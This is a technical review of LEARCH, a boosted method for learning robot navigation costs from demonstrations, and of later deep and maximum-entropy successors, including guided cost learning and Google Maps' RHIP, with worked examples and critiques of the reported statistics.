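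Silver and colleagues treat each section between two waypoints as a separate trial and find the improvement in average cost significant at the 5 per cent level and the improvement in speed significant at the 10 per cent level. Sections of one course share the same weather, kind of terrain and map, so they are not really independent. Results from two courses can show that the learned map was better on those days, but they are much weaker evidence that it would be better at a third site.

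Another weakness is that the scoring uses hand-tuned onboard costs, which reflect the robot's estimate of the terrain rather than how hard the terrain was on the robot. If the perception system underestimates a hazard, a run through it scores well. The team defends the measure by pointing to the system's long record of safe driving, and nothing in the measure's design obviously favours the learned map. Records of emergency stops or wear on the same two courses would have been better evidence.

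In the conference proceedings of June 2008, Silver and colleagues reported more than 150 kilometres driven with learned maps, while the university's copy of the same abstract gives more than 300. In 2009, Ratliff and colleagues reported more than 600 kilometres of driving monitored by the sponsor, plus hundreds of kilometres of other tests. By then the learned maps had been the team's default for two years. Silver and Bagnell, in *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, repeat the figure of 600 and attribute it to the 2008 paper. The distance shows that the maps were reliable enough for routine use at many sites, but it cannot show how much better they were than engineered maps, because most of the driving had no matching run with an engineered map.

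### Costs for Crusher's own sensors

The onboard cost function was a harder target, because engineers had worked on it for more than three years. Version-control records list 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters, and Silver and colleagues estimate the total effort at hundreds of hours. Engineers spent much of that time on repairs after the robot encountered unfamiliar terrain, so hand-tuned costs overfit as well. The training set for LEARCH took less than an hour of driving, which three operators had recorded over several months in different places and weather.

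That comparison somewhat overstates the learned system's advantage, because the system used perceptual features that the team had developed over the same years, and the hour of driving does not include the research that went into corridors, balancing and filtering. The comparison is a fair measure of the work the next sensor change would require, since the team can recompute the features from the recorded raw data and retrain without new driving.

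The team compared four cost functions, testing each on 295 trips between waypoints that totalled nearly 40 kilometres. The team could not score the runs by cost this time because the cost functions themselves were being tested, so it recorded how the robot moved. An asterisk marks a difference from the engineered system that Silver and colleagues found statistically significant in 2010.

| Measure | Engineered | Learned for the global planner | Learned for the local planner | Learned for the local planner, with adjusted targets |
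|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 3.24 | 3.34* | 3.28 | 3.39* |
| Turning rate (degrees/s) | 6.56 | 4.96* | 5.93* | 5.08* |
| Changes of direction per metre | 0.107 | 0.081* | 0.100 | 0.082* |
| Motor current (A) | 7.53 | 7.11* | 7.35 | 7.02* |
| Emergency stops per trip | 0.027 | 0.054* | 0.034 | 0.030 |

Costs learned for the global planner, which has no limits on turning, were too low to make the local planner swerve in time, and emergency stops rose from about 8 to about 16. The problem was that the team had trained the costs for a planner that did not make the final decision, not that the demonstrations or features were wrong. For the last column, the team replaced the driver's path with the manoeuvre that best approximated it before training. The robot then drove faster, turned less and backed up less than it did with the engineered costs. Silver and colleagues suggest that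 the engineered function marked hazards where there were none.

The papers claim only that the two systems are similarly safe, and emergency stops were too rare to support a much stronger claim. The 2009 conference paper counts 8 for the engineered system and 10 for the learned one. If stops are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the learned system's stop rate to the engineered system's runs from about 0.45 to 3.6, so the learned system's rate could be less than half the engineered system's or more than three times as high. The rate in the 2010 table corresponds to 9 stops for the learned system, not 10. The gain in speed has a p-value of 0.15 in the 2009 paper but is reported as significant in the 2010 paper, perhaps because the later analysis compared the systems waypoint by waypoint.

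The reduction in turning is the firmest result, since it appears with all three learned functions and is significant in both papers. A separate system, which estimates costs out to 60 metres, learns from the short-range costs as the robot drives, so it did not need training on demonstrations. Silver and colleagues say that a few more minutes of expert driving are enough to adapt the costs to terrain not covered by the training set, but they report no experiment that measures how many minutes a new site needs.

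## From boosted costs to deep reward networks

LEARCH learns a cost function over features that people have designed. Engineers had spent years turning Crusher's camera images and laser readings into features such as colour class, texture and density. A deep neural network can learn both the features and how to map them to cost, and the rule for training one with a planner in the loop follows from the functional gradient in a few lines.

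### Passing visitation counts back through a network

Let the cost be the output of a network, c_θ(f), where θ is the list of the network's weights. A small change in one weight θⱼ changes the cost of each feature vector f at the rate ∂c_θ(f)/∂θⱼ. Each of those costs in turn changes the objective at the rate [d(f) − p(f)]/N, where d(f) and p(f) count the visits of the demonstrated and the loss-augmented paths. By the chain rule,

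∂R/∂θⱼ = (1/N) Σ_f [ d(f) − p(f) ] ∂c_θ(f)/∂θⱼ.

The bracketed term comes from the planner and is the same difference in visitation counts that LEARCH uses. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives layer by layer from output to input, gives the other factor. There is no need to differentiate the planner, because a small enough change in the costs does not change the planned path, except when paths tie for the lowest cost.

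The map of trees, road and rock shows what changes in practice. Their brightness is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The expert crosses 6 cells of road, and two shortcuts cross 4 cells of trees or 4 cells of rock, each with a total loss of 1. Take a tiny network with two weights, v and m:

cost = 1 + v (brightness − m)².

With m = 0.4 and v = 5, road costs 1.05, trees 1.45 and rock 2.25. The loss-augmented planner chooses the path through the trees, which costs 4.8, compared with 6.3 for the road. The derivative of the cost with respect to m is −1 for road and +3 for trees, so the gradient for m is 6 × (−1) − 4 × 3 = −18. A step of size 0.005 moves m to 0.49 and hardly changes v. Road now costs 1.00, trees 1.76 and rock 1.84. The demonstrated path now has the lowest cost by the full margin, so learning stops after one step.

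Boosting would handle the same mistake differently. Suppose an earlier round had produced the feature (brightness − 0.4)². LEARCH would leave m and v unchanged and add more functions. MMPBoost could refit v, and v = 10 would be enough, but m would stay at 0.4, so rock would have nearly twice the cost of trees, though nothing in the data supports that difference.

| | LEARCH | MMPBoost | Backpropagation |
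|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned in earlier rounds | Fixed | Fixed | Keep changing |
| Their weights | Fixed | Refitted | Keep changing |
| Size of the cost function | Grows, unless the weak learners are linear | Grows | Fixed in advance |
| Trees as building blocks | Yes | Yes | No |

The two procedures also differ in how a correction reaches terrain that neither path crossed. LEARCH leaves this to the weak learner. In a network it follows from the shared weights. To first order, a step of size α changes the cost of any feature vector f′ by

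−(α/N) Σ_f [ d(f) − p(f) ] k(f′, f), with k(f′, f) = Σⱼ ∂c_θ(f′)/∂θⱼ · ∂c_θ(f)/∂θⱼ.

The number k is large if the two costs depend strongly on the same weights. For a linear cost on the grass map, with a constant and the vegetation density as features, k is 1 for road with road, 1 for road with grass, and 1.36 for grass with grass. The gradient of +6 for road and −4 for grass then changes the cost of road by −2 and the cost of grass by −0.56. This is the linear MMP update that lowered the cost of grass when it should have raised it. A network can make the same kind of mistake, and its k changes as its weights change.

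If the network's last step is an exponential, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by c(f), a factor that LEARCH leaves out, so visits to high-cost cells count for more. A small enough step down the exact gradient is guaranteed to lower the objective, except at ties between optimal paths, but the network learns slowly on low-cost terrain.

### Boosting each layer

Grubb and Bagnell (2010), in *Boosted Backpropagation Learning for Training Deep Modular Networks*, combined boosting with backpropagation a year before they published their convergence analysis. Each layer of their network is a boosted sum of weak learners. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the layer's output at each training cell, a new weak learner fits this gradient by least squares, and the layer moves a small step along that learner. The weak learners need useful derivatives because the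 error has to pass through them to reach the layers below. A small change in a tree's input normally leaves its output unchanged, so trees can serve only in the first layer, which has nothing below it to train.

Grubb and Bagnell tested this on satellite images, using the MMP objective with A* as the planner. The first layer turned patches of 5 by 5 pixels into features, and the second turned the features into an exponentiated cost. They trained on four drawn paths and tested on ten paths from another map. When they trained a network of the same structure by ordinary backpropagation, all its costs went towards zero and the planner produced straight paths. The boosted network learned well from the same four paths.

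Grubb and Bagnell suspect that the demonstrated paths contributed more examples than the planned ones, so the quickest way to reduce the objective was to lower every cost. This is the same problem as in the detour around the pond, and it arises because their gradient uses unbalanced counts. The comparison is weaker evidence about boosting than it seems. They used linear weak learners, so both networks could represent the same cost functions. The methods differed in their updates, because a least-squares fit includes whitening. Ordinary backpropagation might have succeeded with balanced counts or with an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight. Grubb and Bagnell report that the two methods did about equally well on other data sets.

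A practical advantage specific to the boosted version is that the penalty on large weights can be tuned separately for each least-squares fit, by cross-validation on that round's data alone, without retraining the whole network for every candidate value. The chosen penalty started small and grew during training. When the penalty was fixed, small values had led to overfitting and large ones had made learning too slow to be usable.

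### Expected visits in place of the best path

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the chain rule and changed the planner. They started from the maximum entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, in which an expert chooses path μ with a probability proportional to e^(−C(μ)), where C(μ) is the path's total cost. Cheap paths are likely, and expensive ones are rare but possible. Training maximises the probability of the demonstrations, which means minimising, for each map,

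C(μᵢ) + log Σ_μ e^(−C(μ)).

MMP's objective is C(μᵢ) minus the cost of the lowest-cost loss-augmented path. Here, −log Σ_μ e^(−C(μ)) replaces that minimum. It is close to the lowest path cost when no other path has a similar cost, and lower when many do. Its derivative with respect to the cost of f is the average number of visits to f over all paths, weighted by path probability. The gradient is therefore still the demonstrated visits minus the planned visits, but the planned visits are now expected values.

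On the grass map, with the shortcut and the road as the only routes, the two gradients compare like this at the costs that exponentiated LEARCH passed through:

| Cost of road, grass | Probability of the shortcut | Gradient with the single best path | Gradient with expected visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 6, −4 | 5.28, −3.52 |
| 0.779, 1.284 | 0.39 | 6, −4 | 2.32, −1.54 |
| 0.607, 1.649 | 0.05 | 0, 0 | 0.30, −0.20 |

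The gradient with expected visits shrinks as the model improves instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The objective has no kinks, so it avoids the back-and-forth that stalls ordinary boosting at a tie. The margin comes from the probabilities rather than a loss field, since the road has to be much cheaper than the shortcut before the shortcut becomes unlikely.

The probabilities also let the model treat an expert's inconsistency as noise. Suppose nine of ten drivers pass the pond on the right, crossing 10 cells of grass, and one goes left, crossing 12. The model's expected visits to grass match the drivers' average of 10.2 when the left route has a probability of 0.1, which happens at a cost of ln(9)/2, about 1.1 per cell. If only six of ten go right, the cost falls to 0.2. MMP, with a total loss of 2 on whichever route the driver avoided, settles on a cost of 1 in both cases because the margin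 sets its scale. The maximum entropy cost instead depends on how consistently the drivers choose the route with less grass. The model can explain occasional detours as noise, but if every driver goes left, the maximum entropy gradient also pushes the cost of grass down without end.

Each training iteration of Wulfmeier and colleagues has four steps:

1. The network computes a reward for every cell of the map.
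2. Dynamic programming works back from the goal and gives each cell a probability for each move.
3. The program sends one unit of probability from the start through those moves and adds up the expected visits to each cell.
4. It subtracts them from the demonstrated visits and passes the difference back through the network.

The second and third steps cover the whole map, while A* explores only part of it.

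### From toy maps to a golf cart

Wulfmeier and colleagues first tested their approach on simulated maps with known rewards, where 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions were random. On Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid where the reward depends on distances to coloured objects, a network with two hidden layers matched the Gaussian process method of Levine and colleagues, but needed more demonstrations to do so. It also overfitted slightly more when the maps contained irrelevant colours. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test LEARCH, but Levine and colleagues had found their own method better than LEARCH on simulated tasks, so the network would probably also have outperformed LEARCH, given enough data.

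Their other benchmark, Binaryworld, shows what a learned representation can do. Every cell is red or blue, and the features of a cell are the nine colours in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. With n for the number of blue cells, a network needs only four hidden units to represent it:

max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6).

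This gives 1 at n = 4, −1 at n = 5 and 0 everywhere else. A regression tree needs at least 252 leaves to represent this rule, because flipping any one cell in a block with four or five blue cells changes the reward, so each such block needs a leaf that tests all nine cells. A boosted sum of smaller trees cannot represent the rule exactly either, because the rule depends on all nine cells at once. The network clearly beat the Gaussian process, the linear maximum entropy method and a method that builds features from logical conjunctions. LEARCH could in principle have used small networks as weak learners here, so the example shows a weakness only in using trees.

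In a third test, the network's input was only which object, if any, occupied each cell, so its own filters had to compute distances and neighbourhoods. It needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached its earlier results with ideal hand-made features.

Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, applied the method to a modified golf cart on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes. Thirteen people drove it more than 120 kilometres over a year, about forty times the distance used to learn Crusher's onboard costs. The input was a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 25 centimetres wide. Each cell held the mean and variance of the heights of its laser points, and a flag for whether any scan had covered it. No engineer supplied a slope or vegetation detector. The networks were fully convolutional, which means they applied the same small filters across the whole grid. One version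 combined features at two scales so that it could recognise large shapes without losing the exact position of a kerb.

The team cut the driving into more than 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres and set aside a random 5 per cent for testing. The trajectories total some 375 kilometres, three times the distance driven, so they must overlap, and a random split puts pieces of the same stretch into both the training and test sets. The test results therefore measure how well a network predicts driving in places it has largely seen.

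In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) used the same data to address a weakness that deep networks share with LEARCH. Only cells near the demonstrated and planned paths produce an error signal, so the network learns little about the rest of the map. Its learned maps showed false obstacles from about 13 metres ahead, the length of the demonstrations. Beyond that distance, the data included only the planner's paths, which only raise costs. To fix this, Wulfmeier et al. first trained the network to copy a hand-written cost map, which gives an error at every cell, and then refined it on the demonstrations.

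| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood of the drivers' paths | Distance between predicted and driven paths |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Learned from random weights | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Copied from the hand-written map, then learned | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Lower is better in both columns. Pretraining reduced the distance by a sixth and barely changed the likelihood. Pretraining matters more for rare hazards. The hand-written rule, a threshold on the range of heights in a cell, treated slopes and underpasses as blocked and could miss stairs. The refined network classified the examples of all three correctly, and it separated safe trajectories from artificial collisions more precisely than the network without pretraining.

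### Learning a cost without a model of the robot

Everything so far assumes that a program can compute what each action does. A planner on a map has that knowledge, but a robot arm pushing a plate into a rack does not, because friction and contact are hard to model. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, removed the assumption by replacing the planner with trial runs:

1. The robot executes its current controller a few times, and the program stores the motions.
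2. The program updates a neural network cost, using the demonstrations and all the stored motions.
3. It improves the controller a little under the new cost, with a limit on how far the controller may change.

LEARCH solves the planning problem completely before each change to the cost. Guided cost learning changes the cost while the controller is still improving, so it never has to fully solve a hard control problem for a cost that the next round will replace.

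The sum over all paths in the maximum entropy objective now has to be estimated from samples. Finn and colleagues use the average of e^(−C(τ))/q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that the controller produces motion τ. Dividing by q corrects for the controller producing some motions more often than others. On the grass map with all costs at 1, if the controller takes the shortcut in nine of ten samples and the road in one, each shortcut has weight e^(−4)/0.9 and the road has weight e^(−6)/0.1. The shortcut's share of the total weight is then 88 per cent, the same as in the exact calculation. The gradient keeps its usual form, demonstrations minus weighted samples.

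A network that reads the robot's raw state can fit 25 demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages sudden changes of cost along a motion, and the other encourages the cost to fall steadily as a demonstration approaches its goal. The second suits tasks with a clear end state and would make less sense for cross-country driving.

Guided Cost Learning (Finn et al., 2016) used 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task to teach a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup. The comparison method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also works from samples but does not improve its sampling as it learns.

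| Task and form of the cost | Relative entropy method | Controller trained along with the cost | New controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The pouring task needed a nonlinear cost, even though the input already included visual features learned by a separate network. Learning the cost directly from pixels failed. The last column matters most for a comparison with LEARCH, which learns a cost so that a planner can reuse it on the next map. With the finished pouring cost, the robot succeeded on only a third of new attempts, and Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost on such tasks. Their method handles robots that LEARCH could not, but on the harder task it lost much of the benefit of a reusable cost.

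### Two ways of planning on the world's roads

Route-finding is close to the problem LEARCH was built for, with known dynamics, many destinations and a fast planner. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares training with the single best path against training with expected visits. It uses 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, on a road network with about 200 million states. It scores each method by the share of trips on which the planner's route exactly matches the driver's.

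The team tried several forms of reward. The linear one and the neural network price a road segment from features such as travel time, distance, surface and road type. The segment-by-segment form instead gives every segment in the graph its own correction, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for car trips in nine test cities:

| Training method | Linear | Neural network | Segment by segment | Network plus segments |
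|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best path with a margin | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| Combined method (RHIP) | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

Choosing the fastest route matched 40.3 per cent of trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7 per cent. The learned models started from the version with penalties, and training with a margin made both the linear model and the network slightly worse.

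The first row is labeled MMP and LEARCH, and its neural network is called Deep LEARCH. That name comes from a 2016 workshop paper by Jim Mainprice and colleagues, *Functional Manifold Projections in Deep-LEARCH*, which applied LEARCH to deep networks. But the Google team ran the chain-rule procedure from the start of this section, which finds the best path on the margin-augmented map, subtracts the visits and takes a gradient step on the weights. It doesn't fit weak learners or add functions, and the listing includes neither balanced counts nor corridors. The row measures what a margin and a single path achieve on noisy human trips, and it can't show how boosted costs would have done.

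The team's settings for this method include a fixed bias just above the margin, apparently to prevent the negative costs that loss-augmented planning can produce. If every segment costs at least 0 and the margin is 0.1, a bias of 0.101 keeps every augmented cost positive. But adding the same amount to every segment also penalises routes made of many short segments, as it did on the grass map. This may explain some of the row's poor results.

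The segment-by-segment corrections do what the raw functional gradient does. They would be useless on a new map, but here later trips use the same roads, and the corrections improved results more than a neural network did. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to cancel the resulting penalty.

Maximum entropy training did better in every column, but it sums over infinitely many paths, including ones that loop, and that sum can be infinite. Single-path planning avoids this problem. On a large open grid with four moves per cell, each extra step multiplies the number of paths by about four and each path's unnormalized probability by e^(−c), where c is the cost per cell. The sum is finite only if c exceeds ln 4, about 1.39, so LEARCH's usual starting cost of 1 everywhere would be too low. The Google team proves the general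 condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the costs, and saw training become unstable when costs came near zero.

The sum also depends on the number of routes. At the final costs on the grass map, the road is about nineteen times as likely as one shortcut. If the field has fifty shortcuts with the same cost, the model gives a 72 per cent probability that a driver will cross the grass. The team's combined method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), limits this effect. It uses the probabilistic planner for the first H steps away from the demonstrated route and Dijkstra's single best path from there to the goal. With H = 0 it reduces to MMP, apart from the margin, and with unlimited H it is maximum entropy. A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. The team suggests that people weigh all the nearby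 alternatives and approximate further out.

RHIP was trained on car trips worldwide, using 1.4 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, and raised exact matches from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. The reported improvement of about 24 per cent for two-wheelers comes only from the test cities. In use, as in Crusher's system, a program assigns a cost to every segment in advance, and an ordinary search returns the single lowest-cost route.

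### What LEARCH anticipated

By 2009, LEARCH had trained nonlinear cost functions through a planner, and a robot had driven hundreds of kilometres using them, years before the deep methods did anything similar. Its influence on those methods is harder to trace, because their similarities to LEARCH have different origins.

Planning inside the training loop is older than LEARCH. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method already solved a planning problem in each round. Wulfmeier and colleagues took the expected visits from Ziebart's 2008 paper and the two dynamic programming steps from later work by Kitani, Ziebart, Bagnell and Hebert. Bagnell co-authored both of those papers and the LEARCH paper, so maximum entropy learning and LEARCH were developed in the same laboratory. In 2009, Ratliff and colleagues noted that Ziebart's method gives a unique probabilistic policy, while LEARCH returns a single deterministic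 one.

Later work on learning nonlinear costs from perception cites LEARCH little. The 2015 paper by Wulfmeier and colleagues cites MMP as a linear method but omits LEARCH, and it aims to improve on Gaussian processes and logical conjunctions. *Watch This* does cite LEARCH. Finn and colleagues cite it as a boosting method that generally works on features instead of raw states, and that needs only an optimal path but still requires known dynamics. Both are accurate descriptions of its limitations. LEARCH could have been extended to learn features, as Grubb and Bagnell showed a year after LEARCH, but handling unknown dynamics would have meant giving up the planner.

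Three systems keep costs from going negative in different ways, and none uses the exponentiated update. The golf-cart network ends in a sigmoid, a function with outputs between 0 and 1. The PR2's cost is a sum of squares, and the Google team restricts its weights so that no reward is above zero. The sigmoid has a drawback. Its derivative, s(1 − s) at output s, falls from 0.25 at an output of 0.5 to about 0.01 at an output of 0.01, so learning almost stops on very low-cost terrain. Wulfmeier and colleagues ran into this saturation and changed the units inside the network to slow it down.

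All three methods stop training early, but for different reasons. LEARCH does so instead of penalizing large weights. The Oxford group added early stopping because a pretrained network needs fewer iterations, and the Google team uses stopping conditions partly to keep maximum entropy training from diverging.

Google's work is the clearest case of direct use. It uses MMP both as a baseline and as one end of the combined method, and Wulfmeier was on the team. In robotics, Osa and colleagues list rough-terrain driving and footstep planning for a four-legged robot as applications of MMP and LEARCH. Bagnell or his students took part in that work. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) trains a convolutional network on expert data to dock a boat, building on the maximum entropy method of 2015.

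### Where boosted trees still fit

Networks do better when the input is raw, as with the golf cart's laser grid, or when the cost depends on a combination of many features, as on Binaryworld. Their advantage shrinks when engineers have already built good features. In Google's maximum entropy results, replacing 3,900 linear weights with a 144,000-weight network raised exact matches by only 0.2 percentage points for cars and 0.5 for two-wheelers. On Crusher's overhead data, a linear cost with a few small trees was enough.

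Small data sets favour trees for the same reason. The Oxford group had 25,000 trajectories and still needed a hand-written map to stabilise the network, while Crusher's costs came from 3 kilometres of driving. As future work, Wulfmeier and colleagues proposed keeping the hand-written cost fixed and learning only how the drivers' preferences differ from it. Boosting works this way, with an engineer's formula as the first function in the sum, and the added functions need not be networks. An engineer could start LEARCH from the logarithm of an existing cost map and add small trees wherever the planner and the driver disagree.

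Neither the Oxford group, Finn and colleagues, nor the Google team included boosted trees in their comparisons, so their studies leave open whether trees would match a network on such a task.
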